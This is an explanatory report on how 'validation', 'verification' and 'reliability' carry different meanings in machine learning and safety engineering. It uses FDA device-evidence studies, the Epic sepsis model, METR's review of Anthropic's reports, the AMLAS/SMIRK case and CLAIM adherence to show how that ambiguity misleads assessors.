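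| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Includes measuring the trained model on the test set | Checking requirements; the "validation data set" is for tuning | Engineering sense, as elsewhere in aviation |

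## How documents that mix the senses mislead reviewers

Writers of assurance documents, such as safety cases, regulatory submissions and system cards, rarely say whose definition of "validation" they are using. Readers rarely notice, because they already know what the word means in their own field.

Suppose developers use a tuning set to choose a network and write that they "validated" it. An assessor from safety engineering concludes that somebody has collected evidence that the product serves its intended use. The developers have told the truth and the assessor knows the standard definition, but the assessor now wrongly believes that the product was tested for its intended use.

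Unfamiliar terms are less likely to mislead reviewers than familiar words with more than one sense. An assessor who has never heard of interval bound propagation will probably ask what it is, but few would ask what "validated" means.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose the safety case for the pedestrian detector begins, "The detector was verified for robustness, validated on 20,000 images and is 99.5% reliable." Every clause can be true in a machine-learning sense but false as the assessor understands it.

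| Clause | What the developers may have done | What an assessor may conclude | Evidence that conclusion needs | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "verified for robustness" | Proved for 1,000 images that changing each pixel by up to one brightness level does not lose the pedestrian | The detector meets its requirements in rain, glare and darkness | A result for each requirement, in each condition, for the version in the car | Which property did you prove, and for which inputs? |
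| "validated on 20,000 images" | Compared 100 networks on 20,000 tuning images and kept the best | The car protects pedestrians in town traffic | Trials of a representative car with ordinary drivers | What did you decide from these images? |
| "99.5% reliable" | Found the pedestrian in 99.5% of test frames | Braking fails in at most one imminent collision in 200 | About 600 representative encounters without a failure | 99.5% of what? |

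The 20,000 images make the second clause sound stronger, and they do make the tuning score more precise. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, luck in choosing among 100 networks would inflate the winner's score by only about half a percentage point. But the score still doesn't show whether the car stops in time or whether drivers leave the system switched on.

The question about decisions works because the answer shows whether the images were a tuning set or a test set. The supplier can answer it without knowing any safety standard, and the assessor can understand the answer without knowing how neural networks learn.

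The third clause needs a unit, because reviewers can't treat a share of frames as a share of encounters. The figure of 600 encounters comes from the formula for failure-free tests at 95% confidence. Those encounters would have to resemble the imminent collisions the car will meet.

The sentence as a whole can also mislead, because its three pieces of evidence may not be independent. The supplier may have taken all the images on the same drives through the same towns. If it never rained at night on those drives, the proof, the tuning score and the test score all leave out rainy nights. "The detector" may also mean different networks in different clauses. Large networks are hard to analyse with proof tools, so the supplier may have proved the property for a small version and put a larger one in the car. The assessor should ask for the version number behind each claim.

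Machine-learning readers can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the car maker's engineers spend six months testing a representative car with ordinary drivers in every condition in its operational design domain, and report that they "validated the braking system". A machine-learning specialist on the review panel may take this for a tuning score, ask where the test set is, and give the trials little weight. The same specialist may expect "verified" to mean a mathematical proof, find test reports and inspection records instead, and conclude that the engineers exaggerated, even though ISO 9000 accepts both kinds of record as evidence.

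Published research can mislead readers in the same way. A reader used to Ripley's terms would have discounted the final test in Gulshan's article on retinal disease as tuning, because the article calls it "validation". This error makes reviewers more cautious, but it can still do harm. If the panel orders another six months of trials for an emergency brake that already works, pedestrians go without the brake during that time.

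### Documented confusion

Regulators and researchers have documented inconsistent use of these words. For example, FDA has asked companies not to call tuning "validation," presumably because its reviewers had encountered the problem.

Medical statisticians have complained about the word "validation" for a different reason. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) describe it as ill defined and inconsistently used. They add that it suggests a model has reached some agreed level of usefulness, and that people may even wrongly assume a "validated" model is approved for clinical use. But a model that performs badly in an external validation study has still been externally validated, and its seller could truthfully say so. Collins and colleagues therefore consider it unhelpful and arguably misleading to call a model "validated" just because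 such a study exists. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) state the objection in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

The pedestrian summary has the same defect. "Validated on 20,000 images" doesn't give a result, so even an assessor who correctly identifies the activity doesn't know how it turned out.

Collins and colleagues also object to how researchers use "independent". Many split one dataset at random and call the two parts independent because no patient appears in both. The patients still come from the same source, so this is only internal validation. A reader who takes "independent" to mean an external test will again think the model was tested more stringently than it was.

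The problem extends beyond medicine. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) reports that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists differ in how they use "evaluation", "testing" and "assessment". It proposes a common vocabulary but itself uses "validation" in two senses. It describes "model validation" as assessing a newly trained model on a validation dataset, then defines "validation" as confirming that a model or system meets its intended uses or its users' expectations. Assessing a model on a validation dataset would not normally meet that second definition.

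These sources are good evidence that usage varies and that experts consider the variation a problem. They don't show how many reviewers have drawn a wrong conclusion, because none of them includes a test of readers.

### Approvals with little public evidence

Studies of AI medical devices document another gap, between what readers may assume about an approved product and what its public records contain. Nearly all such devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a clinical study.

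In 2024, researchers at the University of North Carolina examined 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022 and found no clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%), MedTech Dive reported. According to AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds*, the study's first author, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, warned that FDA clearance does not mean anyone has properly evaluated a device's clinical effectiveness on real patient data.

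Two later studies covered more devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public FDA records of 903 devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials and publications. The share of devices "with evidence" depends mainly on what the researchers counted:

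| Devices | What counts as evidence | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|
| 521, authorised 1995–2022 | Clinical validation data | 57% |
| 903, listed by August 2024 | A reported clinical performance study | 56% |
| The same 903 | A study that the record describes as prospective or randomised | 6% |
| 1,357, authorised by December 2025 | A linked trial in the public register | 2.5% |
| The same 1,357 | A linked trial of outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 0.2% |

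The percentage falls between 2022 and 2025 because the rows require different kinds of evidence, not because the evidence got worse. A retrospective study, which runs the model on stored records, is enough for the first two rows, but the last requires a trial that measured whether patients fared better. All these studies are validation in some sense, so one paper could report that 57% of AI devices are validated and another that 0.2% are, both with correct arithmetic.

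The lowest figure needs some caution because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA's summaries, and would miss any that weren't linked. They also point out that missing public evidence does not prove weak oversight, since FDA has information that outsiders can't see. Nor is it reasonable to require every product to have a trial that measures patient deaths. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a substantial share of authorisations now concerns AI functions inside imaging equipment. If such a function only makes a scan less grainy, a careful comparison of images may be enough.

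The records that Windecker's team read are the closest to the invented summary. Of the 903 devices, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, but for 259 of those the record didn't specify whether the study was retrospective, prospective or randomised. Only 183 had a figure for sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the device recognises. A hospital that looks up a device without these details may learn that a study took place, but not how it was done or how many sick patients the device missed.

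Another 218 records stated that there was no such study, and 180 didn't mention whether there was one. Readers can easily confuse these groups. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper about how misused language distorts thinking about medical AI, describes 44% of the same 903 devices as having studies that were not publicly reported. That figure appears to combine the 24% with no study and the 20% whose records didn't mention whether there was one. At most 20% can have had an unreported study. This is a documented misreading, but of a gap in the records rather than of the word "validation".

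Missing information about validation may be a warning sign. Figures from Windecker and colleagues imply that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported study, 7.8% of those whose records stated that there was no study, and 7.2% of those whose records had no information either way. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 950 devices, 60 of them recalled. After adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also identifies missing information about clinical studies as one of the factors most strongly associated with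 recall.

This association doesn't prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls. In Windecker's data, manufacturers recalled about 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2% of software-only devices. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to an AI model, and Lee's team did not list hardware among the factors they adjusted for. If hardware products also report fewer clinical studies, product type could explain part of the association. Reviewers still have reason to ask about a record that reports no clinical study.

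### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

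Like the 20,000 images, this large number leaves the main questions unanswered. A reviewer can't tell from it how many encounters Epic used for development and how many for validation, or what counted as sepsis.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an external test in 2021. They used 38,455 hospital stays, in about 6.6% of which the patient developed sepsis. Epic had reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it in 76% to 83% of random pairs. At Michigan the figure was 63%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The alert threshold that the researchers examined produced the following results per 1,000 stays:

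| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a good score could partly reflect what the doctor had already noticed.

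Epic's validation thus measured how well the model predicted one outcome, but hospitals needed to predict a different one early enough to act. A hospital that read "validated" could assume that the model recognises sepsis at the bedside, which closely resembles the failed inference. Nobody has shown how many hospitals reasoned this way, but Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

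Later tests varied widely. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external results for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared the company's own results for several models with pooled results from outside researchers. The scale is the same as above, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking:

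| Epic model | Epic's own result | Pooled external result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of a patient's condition | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

External testing almost exactly reproduced Epic's figure for its deterioration tool, but not its figure for its missed-appointments tool. A hospital with only Epic's figures couldn't have known which to trust. The review's title calls all these tools "externally validated", which is correct in the medical sense, but a buyer who saw only the title might think it means the tools performed well.

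Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first version at every site. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were consistent with this.

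The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't produce dependable scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

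As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first. The studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the weaker model led to deaths.

### Where harm is only argued

The claim that misused words themselves make AI systems more dangerous rests on argument. Khlaaf makes that argument most directly, warning that safety terms can give people a false sense of assurance about what a system has achieved if its developers haven't done the rigorous work the terms imply.

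One of Khlaaf's examples is "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs, which developers then use to update the model. A bank's security officer who reads that a chatbot "passed red teaming" may think the developer has shown that it can detect and respond to an attack, when testers may only have asked the chatbot difficult questions and recorded its answers. Khlaaf would call much of this work boundary or stress testing, and argues that using the right name also helps developers find existing methods for doing it well.

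Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls. They say AI assurance can fail by addressing the wrong risks, using inadequate techniques, or not communicating its claims to the public and others who depend on them. They advise caution with terms such as "safety", "risk", "confidence" and "model", which have specific meanings that differ between communities.

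Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation suggests why confusion about "validation" could matter more than confusion about "verification". They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements validation, where engineers establish that the requirements deal with every hazard. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Its engineers had not dealt properly with the hazard that one faulty sensor could cause the flight-control software to push the nose down.

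If AI follows the same pattern, an assessor who mistakes a tuning score for validation will accept as done the step that most needs scrutiny. The concern is reasonable, but the papers by Khlaaf and by Bloomfield and Rushby are position papers, and neither identifies an accident caused by a misunderstood word.

### What evaluators inside AI companies can check

Developers of the most capable AI models publish risk reports, which argue that a model's dangers are acceptable, and system cards, which describe how they tested it. Some of the evidence stays secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious users, while details such as the computing power used for training are commercially sensitive. If a word in such a report is unclear, the public can't check the secret evidence to find out what it refers to.

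Wording can mislead reviewers even when a document uses none of the three words. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. The evaluator METR, which could read that version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public phrase was as consistent with a factor of 1.3 as with the central estimate, and readers had no way to tell which was correct.

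METR had similar access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its staff saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark where their conclusions rested on non-public evidence. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review (METR, 2026).

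OpenAI took part in a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google and Meta in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. If their access covers the relevant records, such evaluators can settle questions that a system card leaves open, including how many times developers ran a test before reporting its result,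 whether the tested model is the released one, and what the "validation" consisted of.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "verify" in yet another sense when he says he wants embedded evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). This sense is close to the one in ISO 9000, since the evaluators compare something with stated requirements, but they check the company's conduct. A company can keep every promise about how it tests a model and still find that the model behaves badly. If METR found that the company had kept its commitments and a news report shortened this to "METR verified the model's safety", readers would credit METR with a conclusion about the model that it hadn't reached.

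SE Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses), and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. These objections apply most strongly when an evaluator is trying to force a company to change course. An evaluator needs less power to find out what a word in a report refers to, but must still be willing to publish an unwelcome answer.

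### Is weak evidence the real problem?

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that vocabulary matters little, and that time spent on definitions might be better spent on trials. Competent reviewers don't approve a product because a summary contains the word "validated". They ask for the data, the protocol and the list of failures. A better word would not have helped Epic's first model recognise sepsis, and there were no results to describe for the 218 devices with no clinical performance study.

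The cases above largely support this. The sepsis model did badly because of how Epic built and measured it, and the device counts concern missing or unpublished studies. A reviewer who has to choose between a clear glossary and an external test should choose the test.

But reviewers need a reason to ask for data. An assessor with two weeks to review a safety case of dozens of documents uses the summary to decide where to look, and may well spend the time on parts not marked "validated". And many people who rely on these documents can't demand the data. A hospital pharmacist can't require a manufacturer to explain one of the 180 silent records, and a citizen can't read the redacted pages of a risk report.

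The wording can also affect how much evidence gets collected. Suppose the detector's developers tell the car maker that "validation is complete", and a manager who takes "validation" to mean road trials cancels the ones planned for the spring, which leaves the evidence weaker. It is hard to say how often something like this happens.

None of the device counts, sepsis studies or position papers isolates the effect of wording, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could. Researchers would give two groups of assessors the same safety case with one difference in wording. One group would read that the detector was "validated on 20,000 images", and the other that the developers compared 100 networks on those images and kept the best. The researchers would then record the assessors' questions and whether they accept the system. If both groups ask for the road trials equally often, the sceptic is right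 about trained assessors, though perhaps not about hospital buyers or the public.

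## Ways of keeping the senses apart

The simplest remedy is to stop using the ambiguous word. Researchers in medical imaging have tried this with CLAIM, a checklist of 44 items that authors should report when they publish a study of AI on X-rays or other scans. The 2024 update, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), discourages "validation" because medical professionals may take it to mean a test against what is "valid" or true. It recommends "tuning" or "model optimization" for choosing a model's settings, "internal testing" for testing on data held back from the same pool, and "external testing" for testing on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. A panel of 72 physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians took part in both rounds of the survey behind the update.

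TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, uses "evaluation" where the earlier TRIPOD guideline used "internal validation" and "external validation", according to Walston and colleagues.

"Tuning" works well as a replacement for "validation" in the machine learning sense. An assessor who reads that the pedestrian detector scored 92.4% "in tuning" is unlikely to think that the car was tested on the road, and will probably ask for a figure from a later stage.

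The other new terms are easier to misread. In CLAIM, "internal testing" means measuring the finished model on data that were not used to develop it. In its draft guidance, however, FDA counts what AI developers call internal testing as part of development. So if a company follows CLAIM in a journal article, an FDA reviewer could mistake its final test for a step in building the model. "Evaluation" has a similar problem, because the EU AI Act uses that word in its definition of tuning data.

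The old word is also hard to eliminate. The new CLAIM still has an item on how authors "validated" their methods for explaining a model's results. Readers will also find "validation set" in older papers and in the AI Act, so they will need to know both vocabularies for years.

### Keeping the word and defining it

Walston and colleagues recommended almost the opposite in the same year. They want medical researchers to adopt machine learning's "training set", "validation set" and "test set", because the people who build the models already commonly use these terms. They accept "tuning set" as an alternative. They also want every paper to define its terms, as Milea's team did in the appendix to its 2020 article on optic nerve swelling.

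An author can define a term in one or two sentences, and this works whichever term the author prefers. But readers often see only the title and abstract, which rarely have room for definitions. Someone who reads "Development and Validation" in a title won't look in an appendix to find out which sense of "validation" is meant.

Walston and colleagues expected future guidelines for medical AI to follow the 2020 version of CLAIM, which included machine learning's terms, but the 2024 update advised against using "validation". In 2019, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues had recommended "validation test set" for the final test and "tuning set" for the data used in development. An author can therefore cite published advice for using "validation" before the model is finished, after it is finished, or not at all.

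### Keeping the engineering definitions

Systems engineers have less reason to change how they use the words. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in the online reference work Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, Pullum holds that the high-level definitions of verification and validation stay the same when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the learned component as a subsystem and check it, and its connections to the rest of the system, as they would any other.

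Pullum thinks the methods have to change. In a survey that Pullum cites, engineers named among their main difficulties the lack of an "oracle", a way to tell the right output for every input. One way around this is metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, they might mirror a street image and check that the detector still marks the pedestrian, now on the other side, without needing to know in advance where the pedestrian is.

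This position has the advantage of applying the same criteria to the camera, the brakes and the neural network. Each must meet its requirements and serve the car's intended use. But it doesn't give developers a name for their tuning data. Even when the general definitions are stable, usage can still vary in the details. Pullum's article uses "data validation" for checks on files and imported values, and it defines reliability as loosely as ISO/IEC 22989 does.

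The recommendations differ as follows when a supplier applies them to the pedestrian detector:

| What the supplier does | Tejani and colleagues | Walston and colleagues | Pullum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares networks on tuning images | Tuning or model optimization | Validation, or tuning | No special term |
| Measures the chosen network on unused images from the same towns | Internal testing | Internal testing | Verification, if there is a requirement to compare with |
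| Measures it on images from another country | External testing | External testing | Verification, if there is a requirement to compare with |
| Tries the finished car with ordinary drivers | No special term | No special term | Validation |

A supplier that follows both Walston and Pullum will write "validation" for both the first row and the last, which is the confusion everyone wants to avoid. Following Tejani and Pullum instead, or using Walston's alternative term "tuning set", limits the word to the last row, so the three positions are easier to reconcile than they look.

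Under this compromise, only machine-learning developers have to give up a word. The best reason for this is that they have a short synonym they already understand, while safety engineers would have to replace a term used throughout their laws and standards. The compromise fails where the law itself uses the machine-learning term, as the AI Act does, and it doesn't help with "verification" or "reliability".

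### A requirement's path through AMLAS

Engineers can give every activity a fixed place in the project instead of regulating how people use the words. AMLAS, the method Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, does this in six stages that run alongside the development of a learned component. Borg and colleagues published the results of every stage for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system, so a reader can follow a requirement from the hazard to the evidence.

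**Scoping.** The hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian and fails to brake. The whole system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers then decide which part of this requirement depends on the learned component. They don't mention accuracy or any other machine-learning measure yet.

**Requirements.** Next, the engineers make the requirement measurable. SMIRK's component must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar data imply a collision within four seconds. In such cases, it may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres. AMLAS then requires engineers to validate the requirements, for instance through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The SMIRK team held a formal inspection, which added two requirements: the component must recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance.

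The engineers write requirements for the data as well. SMIRK's images had to include every type of pedestrian in its operational design domain, at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The team then produced three datasets, one each for development, internal testing and verification.

**Learning.** The developers trained the network on about 80% of the development data and used the rest, 27,843 images, to set the confidence score above which SMIRK treats an object as a pedestrian. They called these images validation data, but under AMLAS they are development data, so the score on them can't be used as final evidence. The developers then measured the network on the internal test data. Under AMLAS, developers can use this set repeatedly to compare candidate models, so a score on it can be too high, just like a score on the data used for tuning.

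**Verification.** Engineers from a company that had no part in building the network tested it on the verification data. AMLAS requires at least one such check, either a test or a mathematical proof, for every requirement. Anyone who uses a proof must justify in writing why the proved property represents the requirement.

**Deployment.** Finally, the team put the network into the complete system and ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The detector detected the pedestrian, but braking hardly slowed the car before it hit them.

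### What the published numbers reveal

SMIRK also has a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data. The team needed it because the detector alone produced too many false detections, such as simple cones and spheres in the simulator that it took for people. The cage solved that problem but also rejected some real pedestrians:

| Test within 50 metres | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
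|---|---|---|
| Internal test data | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Verification data | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Construction worker, a part of the verification data | At most 0.2% | About 9% |

The cage seemed almost harmless on the internal test data. On the verification data, which contained people the developers had not used, the complete component missed ten times as many. A separate dataset is meant to reveal such differences. The 3.2% miss rate is still well within the 7% limit.

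The last row is calculated from the published counts. The cage caused 2,762 additional misses in the verification data, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were images of the construction worker. The data contain about 29,000 images of the worker at that distance, which gives a miss rate of roughly 9%. The component meets the limit on average but not for this worker, although one requirement from the inspection was that appearance should make no difference. Perhaps the work clothes differed too much from the casual and business clothes in the training images.

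The misses could matter more than the percentage suggests, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps ignoring that object whatever later images show. The system tests included four encounters with the worker, plus four slightly altered versions, and SMIRK passed all eight. But even if the eight tests were independent, passing them would rule out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence.

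Another requirement doesn't match the limit used to verify it. Under the requirement, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 99% of sequences of five images. That leaves 1% of sequences that may have more misses, but the limit in the verification table is 3%. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss. Borg and colleagues concluded that all requirements were met, but this result meets only the limit in the table, not the requirement as written.

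An outsider can find such things because AMLAS gives every requirement, dataset and result its own identifier, and Borg and colleagues published them. Their wording would not have helped, because they use "validation" for inspecting the requirements, checking the data and tuning the network. They also describe ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, in which verification covers known hazardous scenarios and validation is the search for unknown ones.

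AMLAS takes a lot of work, with 34 pieces of evidence for a very simple system. It also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves engineers to justify them elsewhere. SMIRK's limits came largely from earlier work. The team took one of them, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an illustrative example in AMLAS and then checked in the simulator that it was workable. A reader can trace that figure, but it does not come from an analysis of how many missed detections would be tolerable in a car.

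### Aviation's W-shaped process

EASA, the European aviation regulator, adapted the traditional V of systems engineering into a W. The idea came from a 2020 joint project with the company Daedalean, and EASA (2021) set out the steps again in the report on a second project.

The first half of the W covers learning. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, manage the data, plan the learning process, train the model and verify the learning process. Training is the first low point of the W, and verifying the learning process is the middle peak. The second half covers the product. Engineers implement the model in the form that will run on the aircraft, verify that version and integrate it. They also check the data and the learning independently, and finally compare the results with the requirements for the component and the system around it.

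The second descent is useful because the network that developers test on their own computers can differ from the one in the product, for example after compression. A V could easily group both tests under one heading, whereas the W places tuning in the first half, before the middle peak. If a supplier reports that it has "validated the model", an assessor can ask where in the W this happened, and so learn whether the supplier means a tuning score or a test of the installed version.

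But a place in a diagram doesn't guarantee that anyone can produce the evidence. Christensen (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, reports criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. EASA saw a need for efficient and practicable means of compliance, so it started a research project, MLEAP, to recommend methods and tools for meeting its objectives. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing their own lifecycle, so aviation may end up with two sets of names for these steps.

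### Claims that do without the labels

A structured safety case makes the words even less important. In AMLAS, engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They put a claim at the top, such as "the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it", the smaller claims that together support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. They also attach the context in which each claim holds, the assumptions behind it and why they think the evidence is sufficient.

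The diagram helps only if the claims are specific. "We validated the detector in rain" would be as unclear in a box as in a paragraph. To be checkable, a claim has to state a property, the conditions in which it holds, a measure and the confidence that the evidence supports. The supplier of the invented pedestrian detector could replace the sentence about rain with this:

| Part of the claim | What the supplier writes |
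|---|---|
| Property | Version 4.2, running on the car's computer, marks the pedestrian before the car comes within 30 metres |
| Conditions | Rain, on town roads at up to 50 km/h, by daylight or under street lamps, for people on foot or in wheelchairs |
| Measure | It does so in at least 99% of encounters |
| Confidence | 95%, from 300 encounters without a failure, which a separate team recorded on streets that the developers had not used |

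The table uses none of the three disputed words, and an engineer from either field would understand it in the same way. An assessor can also see what to challenge. Suppose only 10 of the 300 encounters involved a wheelchair. Ten successes support a rate of at least 74% for wheelchair users, at 95% confidence, so the supplier must either collect more encounters or exclude wheelchair users from the claim. If the supplier excludes them, the car maker has to deal with the hazard in some other way.

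The original sentence could also have meant that drivers were satisfied with the system in wet weather, which would need a separate claim with its own evidence. Splitting one vague sentence into several claims makes the document longer, and a hurried reader may read only the summary, so the supplier should state the most important claims there in full.

Precise numbers can also make readers overconfident. The 95% figure accounts only for chance, so the supplier still has to argue in words that the chosen streets were typical and that the testers noticed every failure.

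This form suits a product with a known use. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which Habli and colleagues describe as created without explicit consideration of the system that will contain it. The developer of such a model can't fill in the row for conditions for every hospital or bank that may use it. Habli and colleagues therefore want a separate argument about the model's general capabilities, connected to a safety case for each system built on it. A hospital would then have to state its own conditions and collect its own evidence instead of copying the developer's figure.

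### Do authors follow the advice?

The best evidence on whether such advice changes behaviour concerns CLAIM. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier reviews that had checked which checklist items papers reported. Its broader analysis covered 33 reviews with 1,458 assessments of papers. A more detailed analysis used 421 papers with a result for each of the 42 items in the 2020 version.

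The median paper reported 26 items. The median share of applicable items reported was 68%, and one paper in ten reported less than half of the items that applied to it. Of the papers to which each item applied, at least half did not explain their sample size, state the statistical uncertainty of their results or analyse the cases that the model got wrong. These gaps matter more to an assessor than whether a paper says "validation" or "tuning".

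Papers published after the checklist came out reported a larger share of the applicable items than earlier papers did, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of items reported did not differ significantly, so the improvement depends partly on which items the readers judged applicable. There was also no significant trend from year to year after 2020.

A comparison of papers before and after 2020 can't show that CLAIM caused the improvement. Journals and reviewers may have become stricter for other reasons, and authors may have reported an item without knowing about the checklist. The sample is also lopsided, since 222 of the 421 papers came from a single neuroradiology review. Judging whether an author has reported enough is partly subjective, but only 3 of the 28 reviews with several readers measured how well those readers agreed.

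Koçak and colleagues relied on scores against the 2020 checklist, which predates the advice against "validation". Papers were scored on whether they reported each item, whatever words they used, so a paper that called its final test "validation" could get full marks if it described the data properly. The review therefore doesn't show whether authors have changed their vocabulary since 2024, or whether readers make fewer mistakes when authors do.

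Walston and colleagues see medical articles moving towards machine learning's terms after 2018, but they illustrate this with one well-known article and don't count how many authors made the change. To measure it, researchers would have to classify each use of "validation" in a large sample of papers by what the authors did with the data.

SMIRK is evidence that a team other than the inventors of AMLAS can carry out the whole method and publish the result. No second team built the same system without AMLAS, so the project can't show whether the method made SMIRK safer or only easier to inspect.
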